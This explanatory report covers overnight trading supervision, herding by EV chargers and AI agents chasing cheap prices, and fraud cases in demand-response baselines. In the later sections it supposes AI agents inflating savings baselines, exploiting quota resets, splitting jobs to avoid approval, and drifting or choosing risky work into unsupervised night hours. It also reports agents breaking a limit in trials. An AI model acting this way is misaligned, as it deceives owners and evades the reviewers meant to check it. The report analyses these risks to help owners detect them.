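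The five-second limit applies only to the alert. Under the regulation, staff must respond "in a timely manner", which is much harder for a firm to test in advance. Citigroup's software produced its 284 notices almost at once, but nobody acted on them.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes. Brokers must also make sure that their surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades, and neither requirement has an exception for the night.

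### Trading shares around the clock

American exchanges are about to test these arrangements at night. Nasdaq plans to start trading shares 23 hours a day on Sunday 6 December 2026, and *Nasdaq Aims to Debut 23/5 Trading on 6 December 2026* (Basar, 2026) reported in April that the exchange had regulatory approval. According to *24-Hour Trading*, a summary of Nasdaq's plans by the law firm Cooley, the trading week will run from 9 p.m. on Sunday to 8 p.m. on Friday, New York time, with an hour's pause each evening. Shares will trade for 115 hours a week, up from 80 under the present schedule of 4 a.m. to 8 p.m.

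Night trading already exists on a smaller scale. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) mentions private trading venues such as Blue Ocean that were open overnight in January, before any exchange had started. Large exchanges and their shared systems are due to join in December. The TRADE's *National Securities Clearing Corporation goes live with 24/5 clearing* reported that the organisation that clears American share trades, standing between buyer and seller until the trade settles, had started operating around the clock on weekdays.

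Cboe, another exchange operator, has the same target date and lists four conditions for starting: the regulator's approval, real-time clearing throughout the night, shared feeds that carry every exchange's prices, and company announcements before 9 p.m. None sets a minimum number of people at each broker. Cboe adds that some members will need extra permission from their clearing firms, which settle their trades. A clearing firm could lose money if a member's software malfunctioned at 3 a.m., so it has a reason to ask who will be monitoring that software.

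The shared price feeds also matter for supervision, because anyone monitoring an algorithm needs a reliable price to compare its trades with. An exchange named 24X asked to open at night before the feeds were ready, and the SEC called the request "novel".

Brokers still have to staff the extra hours, and filling one seat for 115 hours a week takes about three full-time employees, compared with two for 80 hours. A broker with an office in Asia could hand the work over, since the new hours of 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. in New York are 11 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Tokyo during winter. Global Trading's *Cboe's 24/5 offering to launch in December* describes overnight trading as aimed mainly at private investors and people in the Asia-Pacific region, so many customers will be awake then too. But people in Asia were also at work when sterling fell, and Citigroup had a covering desk. A reviewer in Tokyo would need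 the knowledge and authority to stop a New York trader's algorithm, and each handover is another chance for an alert to go to someone who doesn't recognise it.

### From trading programs to AI agents

An AI agent could easily be given the kind of limit that Citigroup lacked. The agent in the database story deletes about 1,300 rows a minute, so a cap of 500 deletions per run would stop it after 23 seconds, whether or not anybody was awake. The cap has to count the whole run because each deletion looks harmless on its own. Hundreds of Citigroup's orders similarly passed a limit that applied to one stock at a time. But an owner tired of interruptions might set the cap at 50,000, which would have been too high to help.

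The Citigroup case also shows that counting staffed hours can mislead, since a rota would have shown the monitoring role as filled by the covering desk that morning. Night staff who receive a coding agent's alerts need to know what an abnormal run looks like and how to stop it. Companies could test this with occasional drills, such as sending a fake alert at 3 a.m. and timing the response.

Traders have a price that everyone can see, an advantage most owners of AI agents lack. Citigroup's trader looked at one number and knew within seconds that something was wrong. Even the covering desk, which missed 284 alerts, noticed that the market was falling. No such number drops when an agent merges the wrong customer records. The engineer could have software compare the number of active accounts with yesterday's, but she would have to think of this check beforehand, and it would reveal only the kind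 of mistake she anticipated.

Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone and sometimes cancel trades already made. After the 2010 crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from where the market had been minutes earlier. An AI provider could suspend its model, but it couldn't recall an email or restore rows already deleted from another company's database. The database's owner has to make recovery possible in advance, with a backup or a delay before deletions become permanent.

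Night staff may be more valuable for AI agents than for trading programs, because an agent can do harm slowly enough for someone to step in. Sterling fell in 40 seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene, and Citigroup's sale lasted 14 minutes. An agent that sends one wrong letter every ten minutes from 2 a.m. will have sent 42 by 9 a.m., and someone who checked at 3 a.m. could prevent 36 of them. That check would come too late if the agent deleted everything in the first half hour.

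These accidents are well known because they were large, so we can't tell from them how often unattended hours cause trouble. A fairer comparison would count mistaken orders per million by day and by night, and how long staff took to stop each one. Night trading on the big exchanges could eventually provide those figures, though the same mistake would still move prices further at night, when trading is thinner.

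## What happens when many agents follow the same price?

A hundred thousand AI agents waiting for the same discount on computing could fill the quiet hours that made the discount possible. One agent alone can't move the price of computing the way one selling program moved the market in the flash crash of 2010.

Herding happens when many independent systems act at the same moment because they follow the same signal. It can happen without any of them making a mistake. If electricity gets cheaper at 12:30 a.m., every car charger in a street that waits until then is doing what its owner wants. But the price was low because few people used power at that hour, and that stops being true once enough chargers wait for it. The best measurements of herding come from British homes with electric cars, and there is much less evidence for AI agents.

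### A new peak at one in the morning

Rowland's *The emerging EV overnight demand peak* describes smart-meter readings from 854 homes during a week in November 2024. The homes belong to volunteers on a panel run by Energy Systems Catapult, a British energy research organisation. In the 446 homes without an electric car, demand peaked between 5 and 5:30 p.m. In the 408 homes with one, it jumped at 12:30 a.m., when a popular tariff becomes cheap, and fell sharply at 5:30 a.m., when the cheap period ends. With electric cars in about half the homes, the night peak was twice as high as the evening one.

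Only about 3% of British homes had a charger when Rowland wrote. She also points out that owners usually charge two or three times a week, so the sample may have shown only a third to a half of the demand these cars could create. More cars might charge at once on the night before a bank holiday.

In *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) at the University of Strathclyde looked for the point at which the night peak overtakes the evening peak. They recruited 96 households with electric cars from the same panel. A company scheduled each car's charging for the cheap hours of its owner's tariff, typically 11:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m., without information about the load on the local network. They fed the recorded charging into simulations of two neighbourhoods of 120 and 205 homes. They varied the share of homes with cars from 10% to 80% and kept the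 other homes' demand the same, so any change came from the cars.

When few homes had cars, charging spread out over the night. Once about 20% of homes had them, a separate peak formed around 1 a.m., and above 30% it was always higher than the evening peak. It reached up to 2.4 times the evening peak in the smaller neighbourhood with a small transformer, and up to four times in the other set-ups. Moving the cars nearer to the transformer or further away made almost no difference, which suggests that the timing caused the problem.

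The neighbourhoods were simulated from recordings of real charging. In the larger one, which had 205 homes, 80% means 164 cars, so some of the 96 recordings presumably stood in for more than one home. That would make the cars look more alike than they are. The 30% threshold avoids this problem because it requires only about 62 cars, fewer than the number of recordings. Rowland's readings also support the finding, but they come from the same panel, so they are not fully independent.

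### From a street to the national grid

A local peak can overload a transformer, but a sudden jump in national demand can cause a blackout, because supply and demand have to match at every moment. National Grid ESO's *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a report that the start-up Sygensys wrote for Britain's grid operator, includes a simple calculation of the risk. Forecasts put 12 to 26 million electric cars on British roads in 2035, and a typical home charger draws 7 kilowatts. If 2% of the chargers switched on together, the jump would be

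12 million × 2% × 7 kW ≈ 1.7 GW

with the low forecast and 3.6 GW with the high one. Sygensys considers this significantly more severe than the loss of supply in August 2019, which cut off more than a million customers. The calculation shows what a small share of chargers could do, but not how likely they are to do it. Sygensys also develops technology to make car charging safer for the grid, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

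Two per cent is a small share partly because people's habits normally differ. National Grid ESO's *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging* (2022), the project's second report, mentions a forecast that demand would exceed 200 GW if every car charged at once in the late 2030s. If drivers plugged in whenever they liked, the evening peak would need at most 25 GW, because only about one car in eight would be charging. Some drivers get home at five and others at eight, and many don't need to charge that day. If the same hour is cheap for everyone, much of this variety disappears.

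### When demand moves the price

Under a fixed overnight tariff, the price stays low however many cars charge. If the price follows demand from one interval to the next, the cars' charging changes the next price, which in turn changes when they charge. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) shows when this loop settles down.

In the simplest version of the model, the market operator assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price at what it costs to produce that much. Consumers adjust to the price, and their new demand determines the next one. In many American markets, each round takes five minutes.

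Suppose the normal price is 10p at a demand of 100 megawatts, and every extra megawatt adds 0.1p to the next price. A disturbance pushes the price up to 11p. The table shows what happens next if consumers cut demand by either 5 or 12 megawatts for each extra penny.

| Interval | Price if consumers cut 5 MW per penny | Price if they cut 12 MW per penny |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.00p | 11.00p |
| 2 | 9.50p | 8.80p |
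| 3 | 10.25p | 11.44p |
| 4 | 9.88p | 8.27p |
| 5 | 10.06p | 12.07p |

With the weaker response, the price returns to 10p. With the stronger one, consumers overreact to the high price, then to the low price that results, and each swing is 20% larger than the last. The price settles if consumers respond less strongly than producers, who in this example supply 10 megawatts more for each extra penny. If consumers respond more strongly than producers, the swings keep growing.

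Roozbehani and colleagues state the general condition for stability in terms of price elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. The market is stable if demand is less elastic than supply at every price. This condition isn't always necessary. In one of their examples, demand becomes twice as elastic as supply and the market is still stable, because part of the demand doesn't depend on the price.

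A stable market can still be volatile. The paper's upper limit for average swings is proportional to 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the highest ratio of the two elasticities, so the limit is five times higher when *r* is 0.9 than when it is 0.5. Better forecasting didn't help much. When the simulated operator predicted demand from several past intervals instead of one, it still couldn't stabilise the market from every starting point once the ratio was above 1.05.

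Roozbehani and colleagues find that consumers won't do much to destabilise the system if only a few of them see the real-time price. But their model assumes that consumers respond only to the current price, and that those who cut back never make up for it later. A car that skips an expensive hour still needs charging, and an agent that puts off a job still has to do it. The postponed work adds to demand when the price falls, which could make the swings larger.

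Only some prices for AI work could form such a loop. DeepSeek's peak hours are fixed, so agents can all start work in the first cheap minute without raising the price that night. Bitrix24 recalculates its hourly prices from actual load. If enough of its customers' agents moved to a cheap Tuesday night, the next timetable might make that night expensive and send them all to Wednesday. This is an inference from how the prices work, and it depends on agents making up a large share of the load.

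### Ten minutes of random delay

Britain's remedy is to make each charger wait for a random time before it starts charging or changes its rate. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* set a default delay of up to 600 seconds, and the charger picks a new delay, to the nearest second, each time. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. The default spreads a 1.7 GW jump over ten minutes, so 400 cars start each second instead of 240,000 at once, and demand rises by 170 MW a minute. The longer delay slows the rise to about 57 MW a minute.

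Owners can cancel the delay. It also doesn't apply when a charger is providing a "response" service to the grid, presumably because the grid needs that response quickly.

The Energy Networks Association's *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?* argues that the networks will need something else when charging demand is higher. It also warns that many owners might override their chargers at the same time. National Grid ESO's first report accepts that random delays soften a jump in demand but warns that demand could still climb by several gigawatts very quickly. If a third of 12 million cars charged on the same night, all starting when the same cheap rate began, they would draw 28 GW. Spreading the starts over ten minutes would still add 2.8 GW every minute, which is more than the whole 1.7 GW jump. The real figure would be lower because owners have different tariffs.

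Another problem is that the delay slows the climb in demand but leaves the peak just as high, because cars that charge for three hours still overlap when they start within ten minutes of each other. A longer delay doesn't solve this. Even if all the cars started at random times between 11:30 p.m. and 2:30 a.m., nearly all of them would be charging at 2:30. Starting half the cars at 11:30 and the other half at 2:30 would halve the peak and still let every car finish by 5:30, but someone has to assign the cars to the two groups.

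Samende and colleagues propose that local network operators pay for this kind of coordination. The operator would give each charging company a share of the network's capacity and reward it for staying between 40% and 70% of that share and for spreading out its demand. A company that went over its share could lose part of the payment. They report no measured reduction in the peak and leave the scheme's real-time use to future work.

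The Energy Networks Association suggests aligning charging with half-hourly prices, but National Grid ESO's second report describes them as too coarse, because every price change can set off another jump in demand. BEAMA, which represents equipment manufacturers, wants to keep random delays to a minimum.

The UK government plans to keep the ten-minute delay and extend it to other appliances. Its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) proposed replacing the 2021 regulations with a single set of rules that also covers electric heating and home batteries. These appliances would need a random delay of up to ten minutes where there is a risk of herding. The government expected the smaller changes for chargers to take effect in the last quarter of 2026, depending on Parliament, and most of the other requirements on 31 December 2027.

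The UK government also plans to license the firms that control appliances remotely. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), applications are expected to open in March 2027, and firms are expected to need a licence from March 2028. A companion decision from Ofgem, the energy regulator, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026), lists grid stability among the reasons for the scheme. Firms that control more than 300 megawatts, equivalent to about 43,000 home chargers at full power, could face stricter cybersecurity rules if Parliament passes a separate bill.

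The scheme has gaps. If Ofgem hasn't processed an application within nine months, the firm gets its licence automatically. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero also wants to exempt firms that control appliances only for the consumer's benefit and provide no service to the grid or to wholesale traders. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that small firms might be exempted too, and that the consultation on the exemptions closed on 7 September 2026. Depending on the final wording, a company that only finds its customers the cheapest hours might need no licence, even though its customers' chargers could all switch on at once, as any other firm's could. The licence will apply only to household-scale equipment such as chargers, heating and batteries, so it won't cover data centres or the agents that run in them.

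### Random delay for AI agents

AI companies have begun to use the same remedy. Claude Code, for example, starts recurring tasks late so that they don't all reach Anthropic's servers at once. A task can be late by up to half the time between runs, so one that runs every ten minutes is at most five minutes late. The maximum delay for any task is 30 minutes, which happens to equal the 1,800 seconds in the British regulations.

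Even without a price, thousands of tasks can coincide because people like round numbers and choose times such as "every night at 2am." One-off tasks scheduled for the hour or half hour start up to 90 seconds early, while those at any other minute start on time. Anthropic therefore suggests 9:03 instead of 9:00 to anyone who needs exact timing.

A random delay spreads out short AI tasks much better than it spreads out car charging. Suppose 30,000 people schedule a two-minute task for 2 a.m. If random delays spread the starts evenly over half an hour, only about 2,000 tasks run at once. If each task took three hours, as charging a car can, nearly all 30,000 would still overlap.

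Herding is also less dangerous on a provider's computers than on a power grid. If too many requests arrive, the provider can queue some and refuse others without causing a blackout. The agents may then finish hours later than their owners expected. This could help oversight if the delay moves the work into the morning, when more people are around to watch it, or hurt oversight if someone had stayed late to watch.

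None of this shifting is designed to help reviewers. An engineer who arrives at nine is unaffected by whether her agent started at 2:00 or 2:30.

### One request, many paused jobs

The electricity grid can also affect AI work directly. Terrell (2026) announced in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* that Google had included 1 GW of demand response in long-term contracts with American utilities. Demand response means paying or prompting electricity users to shift or cut their use when the grid needs it. Google shifts or cuts its use by postponing or limiting some machine-learning work in its data centres during certain hours or times of year.

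One gigawatt equals the demand of about 143,000 home chargers, but a single company, Google, controls it. This helps the grid because Google can reduce its load when power is short and could restart the work gradually. The gigawatt is spread over several utilities, including the Tennessee Valley Authority and DTE Energy, so a request from one utility affects only part of the load. Terrell also says that data centres' flexibility is limited and available only in certain places.

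Such a request might pause customers' agents, but this is an inference, because Terrell mentions only machine-learning work in general, which could mean mostly training new models. Still, if Google had to choose which jobs to pause, those in its deferred tier would be obvious candidates, since those customers have already agreed to wait up to 24 hours.

Suppose a utility asks customers to use less electricity from 4 to 8 p.m. on a hot Friday, and an agent delays a job from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. A reviewer who left at five won't see the result until nine on Monday, 61 hours after the job runs. The agent's owner didn't choose the delay and may not know why it happened. Many other jobs will have been waiting for the same four hours to end, so they could all start together. The electricity industry has a similar worry about chargers that switch back on after a power cut.

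### What this could do to oversight

Herding can cause trouble even during the day. Suppose 30 agents from different teams in one company all wait for a cheap window that opens at noon, as it does in Beijing under DeepSeek's tariff. They finish at about 1 p.m., and one person has to spend ten minutes reviewing each result. By 5 p.m. she has read 24. The other six wait until nine the next morning, 20 hours after the agents finished. She could have kept up if the results had arrived throughout the day. This example assumes that real agents would bunch together, which is an inference from the behaviour of chargers.

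Each team may think it has arranged enough review, because its own agent produces only one result a day. The pile is visible only to someone who looks at all the teams together. A reviewer with 48 results from one agent at least has 48 versions of the same task, whereas these 30 results could involve 30 different systems.

Failures can also happen at the same time. National Grid ESO's second report warns that the failure of one charging company's computer system could have a larger effect than the power-station faults that grid operators usually plan for. AI agents also depend on shared models, cloud services and price lists. Suppose a company has 50 agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given night. If they fail independently, four or more will fail on about one night in 630. If they all depend on one service that fails on 1% of nights, all 50 will fail on one night in 100. The average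 number of failures is the same in both cases, but a person on duty who can handle three at a time will be overwhelmed about six times as often when the agents share a service.

Agents that share a service may lose the benefit of an early warning if they also follow the same price. When agents run at different times of day, someone may notice the first failure and pause the rest, but if they all start at 2 a.m., they may all have failed before anyone reads the first alert. The shared fault can also be in the price list itself. If somebody typed 0.05 instead of 0.5 for one hour, every agent that read the list might start its work in that hour.

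Monitoring could stop as well. If a company checked its agents' logs in a cheap, interruptible tier and a utility's request paused that tier for three hours, agents running at full price would carry on unchecked. A monitor that could read logs 25% faster than they arrived would then need another 12 hours to clear the backlog. This, too, is an inference, and no source reports that Google or anyone else has paused monitoring in this way. It could happen only where a company had marked the monitoring as able to wait and the agents' actions as urgent. If the request also paused the agents, there would be few new actions to check.

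## When does profiting from price differences over time become gaming?

An agent that waits for a cheap hour is gaming the price if its profit comes from distorting a measurement rather than from moving useful work. Temporal arbitrage means profiting from a price difference between two times by moving activity from one to the other. Most of it is harmless, and electricity companies vary their prices to encourage it.

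Suppose a kilowatt-hour costs 40p to produce at 6 p.m., when an old gas plant has to run, and 10p at 3 a.m. A household that charges its car at 3 a.m. instead of 6 p.m. saves the country 30p per kilowatt-hour. If the tariff matches these costs, the household keeps the whole 30p. If the tariff is 30p in the evening and 10p at night, the household keeps 20p and the supplier keeps 10p. Nobody loses, at least until so many cars charge at night that they create a new peak. Deferred AI jobs can help in the same way by using chips that would otherwise sit idle.

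Discounts are hard to cheat. A customer who waits for DeepSeek's half-price hours pays for every token used, and DeepSeek counts the tokens. But grid operators also pay large customers to use less electricity than they otherwise would have. Nobody can observe what a customer would have used, so the operator estimates this amount, called the baseline, from past use. The customer can influence the baseline by changing how much it uses beforehand.

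### A reduction that never happened

A hypothetical paper mill uses 50 MW. Its own generator supplies 40 MW, so it normally draws 10 MW from the grid. It joins a scheme that pays participants to draw less from the grid between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays. The grid operator measures the mill's baseline over five days, and the mill turns its generator off during the scheme's hours on those days.

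| | Mill uses | Own generator | Drawn from grid | "Reduction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joining | 50 MW | 40 MW | 10 MW | – |
| While the operator sets the baseline | 50 MW | 0 MW | 50 MW | – |
| Afterwards | 50 MW | 40 MW | 10 MW | 40 MW |

If power from the grid costs $20 more per megawatt-hour than the mill's own power, the mill spends an extra $44,000 over the five days. If the scheme then pays $70 per megawatt-hour, the mill collects $30,800 a day and recovers that money on the second day. After 130 weekdays, it has received about $4 million for running as it always did. The only real change was in the first five days, when the grid had to supply an extra 40 MW.

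Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, did something very similar in July 2007. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates American wholesale electricity markets, investigated. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), Rumford normally met nearly all of its 95 MW demand with its own generator. The mill turned the generator down by 30 to 40 MW during the scheme's hours on the five days when New England's grid operator measured its baseline. It bought replacement power, which cost it about $120,000 extra.

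The plan came from a consultancy, Competitive Energy Services, which received 5% of the proceeds. Rumford's managers repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and the consultancy told them it was. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the consultancy puts the payment for the first day at $36,193. Rumford's share was 85%, so four such days would have been enough to recover the $120,000.

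An inflated baseline would normally have fallen as the operator averaged in new readings. But the operator left out any day on which it had accepted an offer to reduce use, because otherwise a mill that really cut its use would have lowered its own baseline each time. Rumford took advantage of this rule by offering a reduction almost every weekday at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour. Market prices in those hours were nearly always higher, so the operator accepted, and the baseline stayed inflated for more than six months.

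FERC found that none of these reductions had taken place. New England's electricity customers had paid $3.34 million for them, and Rumford had received $2.84 million of that money.

A smaller mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, used the same method in the same month. It turned down an old generator by 3 MW, which raised its grid consumption from about 16 MW to 19 MW. This cost Lincoln about $10,000, and it received $379,016. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Lincoln, issued the same day as the one against the consultancy, found that Lincoln had asked its electricity supplier to confirm that accepted offers would freeze the baseline.

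Lincoln was less careful about keeping the baseline frozen. The operator didn't accept its offers on seven days, five of them because Lincoln missed the deadline. The ordinary readings from those few days lowered its baseline from 19.4 MW to 17.7 MW by February 2008, which removed about half of the inflation. The scheme would therefore have earned far less if the operator had counted every day.

### What the mills and the consultant argued

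Lincoln and the consultancy admitted turning the generators down but denied fraud. Both argued that no rule specified how a customer with its own generator should set a baseline. The consultancy added that "normal" had no clear meaning for Rumford, whose grid purchases varied from hour to hour. FERC replied that the procedure only required customers to run their plants as usual, and that it did not need to prohibit each trick in advance.

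Lincoln also said its old generator was too unreliable to count as normal, and the company had spent more than $300,000 on repairs the winter before. Unreliability could justify a cautious baseline, but it doesn't explain why Lincoln turned the generator down shortly before 7 a.m. and back up just after 6 p.m., when measurement started and stopped.

Lincoln's argument about what it called "pre-existing" demand response was harder to answer. A mill that already runs a generator relieves the grid by 3 MW every day without being paid for it, while a mill that starts doing so tomorrow gets paid for the same relief. Lincoln had some reason to consider this unfair, because paying only for changes gives nothing to those who acted early. But the scheme was meant to pay for additional reductions when power was expensive, and paying Lincoln for what it already did produced none. FERC rejected the argument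 on the ground that Lincoln had not reduced its use at all.

The consultancy also pointed out that the grid operator had all the meter readings and, after a breakdown in November 2007, had told Rumford to go back to its July baseline. FERC found that the operator did not know how Rumford had produced the July figures. The readings were accurate, but they could not show that somebody had turned a generator down on purpose.

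| | Received | Penalty FERC first set | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford | $2.84 million | $10 million | Paid $3.04 million in all, because it was bankrupt |
| Lincoln | $0.38 million | $5 million | Went into liquidation; both sums became claims on what was left |
| Consultancy | $0.17 million | $7.5 million | Settled for a $708,159 penalty and repaid its share |

Rumford therefore paid only $200,000 more than it had received. It accepted the facts in its settlement but neither admitted nor denied fraud. Lincoln did not pay, so FERC took it to court, and Lincoln filed for bankruptcy while the case was pending. FERC accepted in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) that it didn't know how much Lincoln would pay. The consultancy settled in November 2020, more than 13 years after the five days in July, according to FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020*.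 Its head paid a separate $600,000 penalty.

### New rules and a bigger case

The grid operator acted much faster than the regulator. In January 2008 it told participants that several of them had learned to profit from inflated baselines. In February it raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour and linked it to fuel prices. The operator could now reject more offers, and each rejection added a real reading to the baseline. Rumford stopped making offers as soon as the change took effect.

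The operator chose this indirect remedy because it expected a new baseline formula to take from several months to more than a year. The programme ended in 2012. Enel's *ISO-NE 30 Minute Demand Response*, a participants' guide to another New England scheme, describes a baseline based on the customer's power use over the ten weekdays before each request. The operator then moves it up or down to match the customer's use in the 15 minutes before the request. A customer who can't predict the request would have to waste power for weeks to inflate this baseline, but one who sees a request coming on a hot afternoon might need to waste it for only 15 minutes.

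A much larger case arose in the Midwest, where the grid operator, MISO, also left days with accepted offers out of the baseline. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) concerns Linde, which runs a plant in Indiana that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon and can draw 330 MW. MISO calculated the baseline by looking back 45 days. Linde worked out that seven days of heavy use would give it a high baseline for the next 38. It alternated between about a week of high use, when it made no offers, and about six weeks of lower use, for which it collected payments.

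Unlike Rumford, Linde did use less power on the days it was paid to. But it had planned those levels beforehand around the 45-day formula, regardless of what the grid needed that day, and did not change them when MISO accepted an offer. From 2020, the scheme wasted electricity as well as money, because Linde also ran some equipment only to raise its baseline and released the resulting gases into the air.

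Linde agreed to return $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty, and the utility that had relayed its offers returned another $7.7 million. Neither company admitted or denied a violation. Leaving aside legal costs and damage to its reputation, a company that gained $48.5 million and faced the same terms would end up $10.5 million worse off if caught and $48.5 million better off if not, so the scheme is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is above 82%.

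FERC's rule against manipulation, which it used in the Maine cases, requires proof that someone acted knowingly. In Linde's case, FERC's enforcement staff relied on a simpler rule, which requires anyone selling a reduction to respond when the operator accepts it. The simpler rule would be easier to apply to an AI agent that had inflated a baseline without its owner's knowledge, because FERC would not have to prove what the owner or the agent knew.

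Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that Big River Steel and the utility Entergy Arkansas had settled similar allegations in the same market for $27 million a few months earlier. At the time, MISO had more demand response than any other American grid operator, equal to 10.2% of its peak load in 2022. The law firm Crowell & Moring counts several demand-response settlements in 2024 but only one in 2025. The drop could mean that there was less gaming or that less of it was detected.

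FERC has continued to act against payments for savings that nobody made. In April 2026 it ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million. Although this was an energy-efficiency case, FERC again found that the companies had collected money for a project that did not reduce anyone's use. In October 2026 it approved tougher penalties for customers in MISO who fail to deliver promised reductions. *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties for nonperforming demand-side resources* (Howland, 2026) reports that two commissioners asked for the rules to be monitored in case they drive out customers who perform well.

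### How an AI agent could inflate its savings

The examples below are inferences from how such measurements work. The electricity cases can't show how readily an AI agent would find these methods, because people planned all of them. In the British home-energy trials, some agents produced illegally cheap schedules by breaking a limit, but the bills were accurate.

Suppose an agent's work normally costs $100 a day, and its owner scores it on how far its spending falls below its average for the previous ten days. The agent spends $160 a day for ten days, then goes back to $100. It could raise its spending without changing the work, for example by checking on a task every six minutes instead of just under five, so that the provider's stored copy of the conversation expires before each check.

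If the owner adds up the scores from every day, the agent gains nothing. On the first expensive day its score is −$60, on the second −$54, and so on to −$6, for a total of −$330. When spending returns to normal, the scores go from +$60 down to +$6 and total +$330, which cancels the earlier losses, but the owner has wasted $600.

The agent gains only if some days aren't scored. If the owner treats the ten expensive days as a trial period and starts scoring afterwards, the agent keeps the $330. If the baseline also stays fixed, the agent appears to save $60 every working day, or about $15,000 a year. Rumford's profits also depended on unscored days and a fixed baseline.

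This can happen without anyone intending it. An agent that was careless in its trial period will later seem to save more than one that was frugal from the start, a problem similar to Lincoln's complaint about early action. An owner who uses these scores to choose between agents, or to train them, will favor the careless one.

An agent can also exploit a quota that resets at a known hour. Suppose the owner of the customer database lets the agent delete 500 rows a day, so that a person can check the results before it deletes more. If the count resets at midnight, the agent can delete 500 rows at 11:59 p.m. and another 500 at 12:01 a.m. It has then deleted 1,000 rows in about two minutes without exceeding either day's limit. Waiting for the reset is harmless budgeting when the quota only limits spending, but it is a problem when the quota is meant to give someone time to review the agent's work.

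An agent can also split its spending. If a manager must approve any job above $50, a $120 clean-up needs approval, but three $40 jobs don't. Smaller jobs can be sensible, because an error in the first can stop the other two from running. But if each job has to load the same 200,000 tokens of context for $1, splitting adds $2 to the bill. An owner who finds an agent paying extra for no practical benefit should ask why it split the work. FERC drew a similar inference from Rumford's $120,000, because the purchases made sense only as a way to raise the baseline.

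### If the measurement were perfect

A useful test is whether the agent would still do the same thing if the measurement were perfect. For a paid reduction, a perfect measurement would show exactly what the customer would have used without the payment. The car would still charge at 3 a.m., because the electricity really is cheaper then. Rumford would have kept its generator running, since turning it down would have cost $120,000 and earned nothing. Linde would have had no reason to make gases and throw them away.

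Some cases are harder to judge. Suppose a data centre runs 100 MW of urgent work every afternoon and has another 20 MW of agents' jobs that could run at any hour. It would normally run those jobs at night. Then a utility offers to pay for cuts below the data centre's usual afternoon use, so the operator moves the jobs to the afternoon to have something to switch off. When the utility asks, the data centre does cut 20 MW, but on every other afternoon the grid carries an extra 20 MW that could have run at night.

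The data centre fails the test because a perfect measurement, made against the original night schedule, would show no reduction in use. But it would be hard to catch. Jobs that can wait for a cheap hour can also be moved into the hours that set the baseline. Rumford had to buy expensive power to inflate its baseline, whereas moving these jobs into the afternoon may cost almost nothing if the data centre pays the same price all day. The jobs are also useful, so there is no vented gas to reveal the scheme.

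An owner can run the test directly on an AI agent. FERC had to infer what Rumford would otherwise have done from meter readings, emails and testimony, but an owner can give copies of the same agent the same jobs under different rules, after disconnecting the tools that let it change anything. In the approval example, she could lower the threshold from $50 to $30 and repeat the run several times. If the agent still divides the clean-up into three $40 jobs, it probably has some other reason for that size. If it now divides the work into five $24 jobs, it is probably sizing them to avoid needing the manager's approval.

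## Would agents move risky actions to hours with little supervision?

Some agents already do risky work while nobody is watching, because computing is cheap then or because their owners scheduled it that way. There is no evidence so far that any agent has learned to prefer those hours or picked them to avoid notice. People do favor such hours, some slightly and others strongly.

The agent in the database story could have made its forty thousand deletions at 2 a.m. for any of three reasons. In the story, the timing was a coincidence, because computing happened to be cheap while the engineer was asleep. The agent could also have learned to delete at night, if people had rejected its deletions less often then and its training had made night-time deletions more likely. Or the agent, or someone who had hijacked it, could have chosen 2 a.m. because nobody would see. An engineer who found the rows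 gone at nine might not be able to tell which had happened, since the log could look the same in all three cases.

### How risky work can drift into the night

Scheduling by price can move a larger share of risky work than of safe work to hours with little supervision, simply because the risky jobs happen to be the ones that can wait. Suppose a company's agents do 100 jobs a day. Eighty are answers to staff who are waiting for them, and only 1% of these change any records. The other 20 are background jobs, such as clean-ups and software updates, and half of them change something. If the company runs the background jobs at night, it moves 20% of all jobs but 93% of the jobs that make changes.

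These numbers are invented, but Google's half-price flex service is meant partly for agents that update customer records. If a company's background jobs only write reports and its daytime agents pay refunds, the safest work would run in the cheap hours instead.

Learning to move work to these hours could start with an ordinary performance report. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs by day and 1,000 by night, and 5% of each go wrong. Daytime staff notice 90% of the mistakes and reject 45 jobs. Staff check the night jobs only briefly the next morning, notice 10% of the mistakes and reject five jobs. The agent appears to fail 4.5% of the time by day and 0.5% at night. An owner who trusted these figures would move more work to the night.

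If the company also trained the agent on this record and counted every job as a success unless someone rejected it, the training would favour night work too. This would happen even if the agent had no concept of a reviewer, as long as it had access to the time and some control over when it acted.

This kind of training may be rare. Automatic tests grade an agent the same way at any hour, and the classifier in Claude Code's cloud tasks runs all night. The risk is greater where human rejections are the main feedback. It could also arise without training if an agent keeps notes for later use. Even an accurate note, such as "changes after 10 p.m. go through without questions", might lead the agent to move more of the next month's work to those hours.

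### The advantage of picking the hour

With choice, the timing depends on who is watching. A standard argument about inspection says that someone takes a risky step if the gain is greater than the chance of being noticed times the penalty:

gain > *p* × penalty

Suppose a company has a 90% chance of noticing a risky action during the eight hours when its reviewer is on duty and a 10% chance during the other 16. The average over the whole day is

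(8 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.1) / 24 ≈ 0.37

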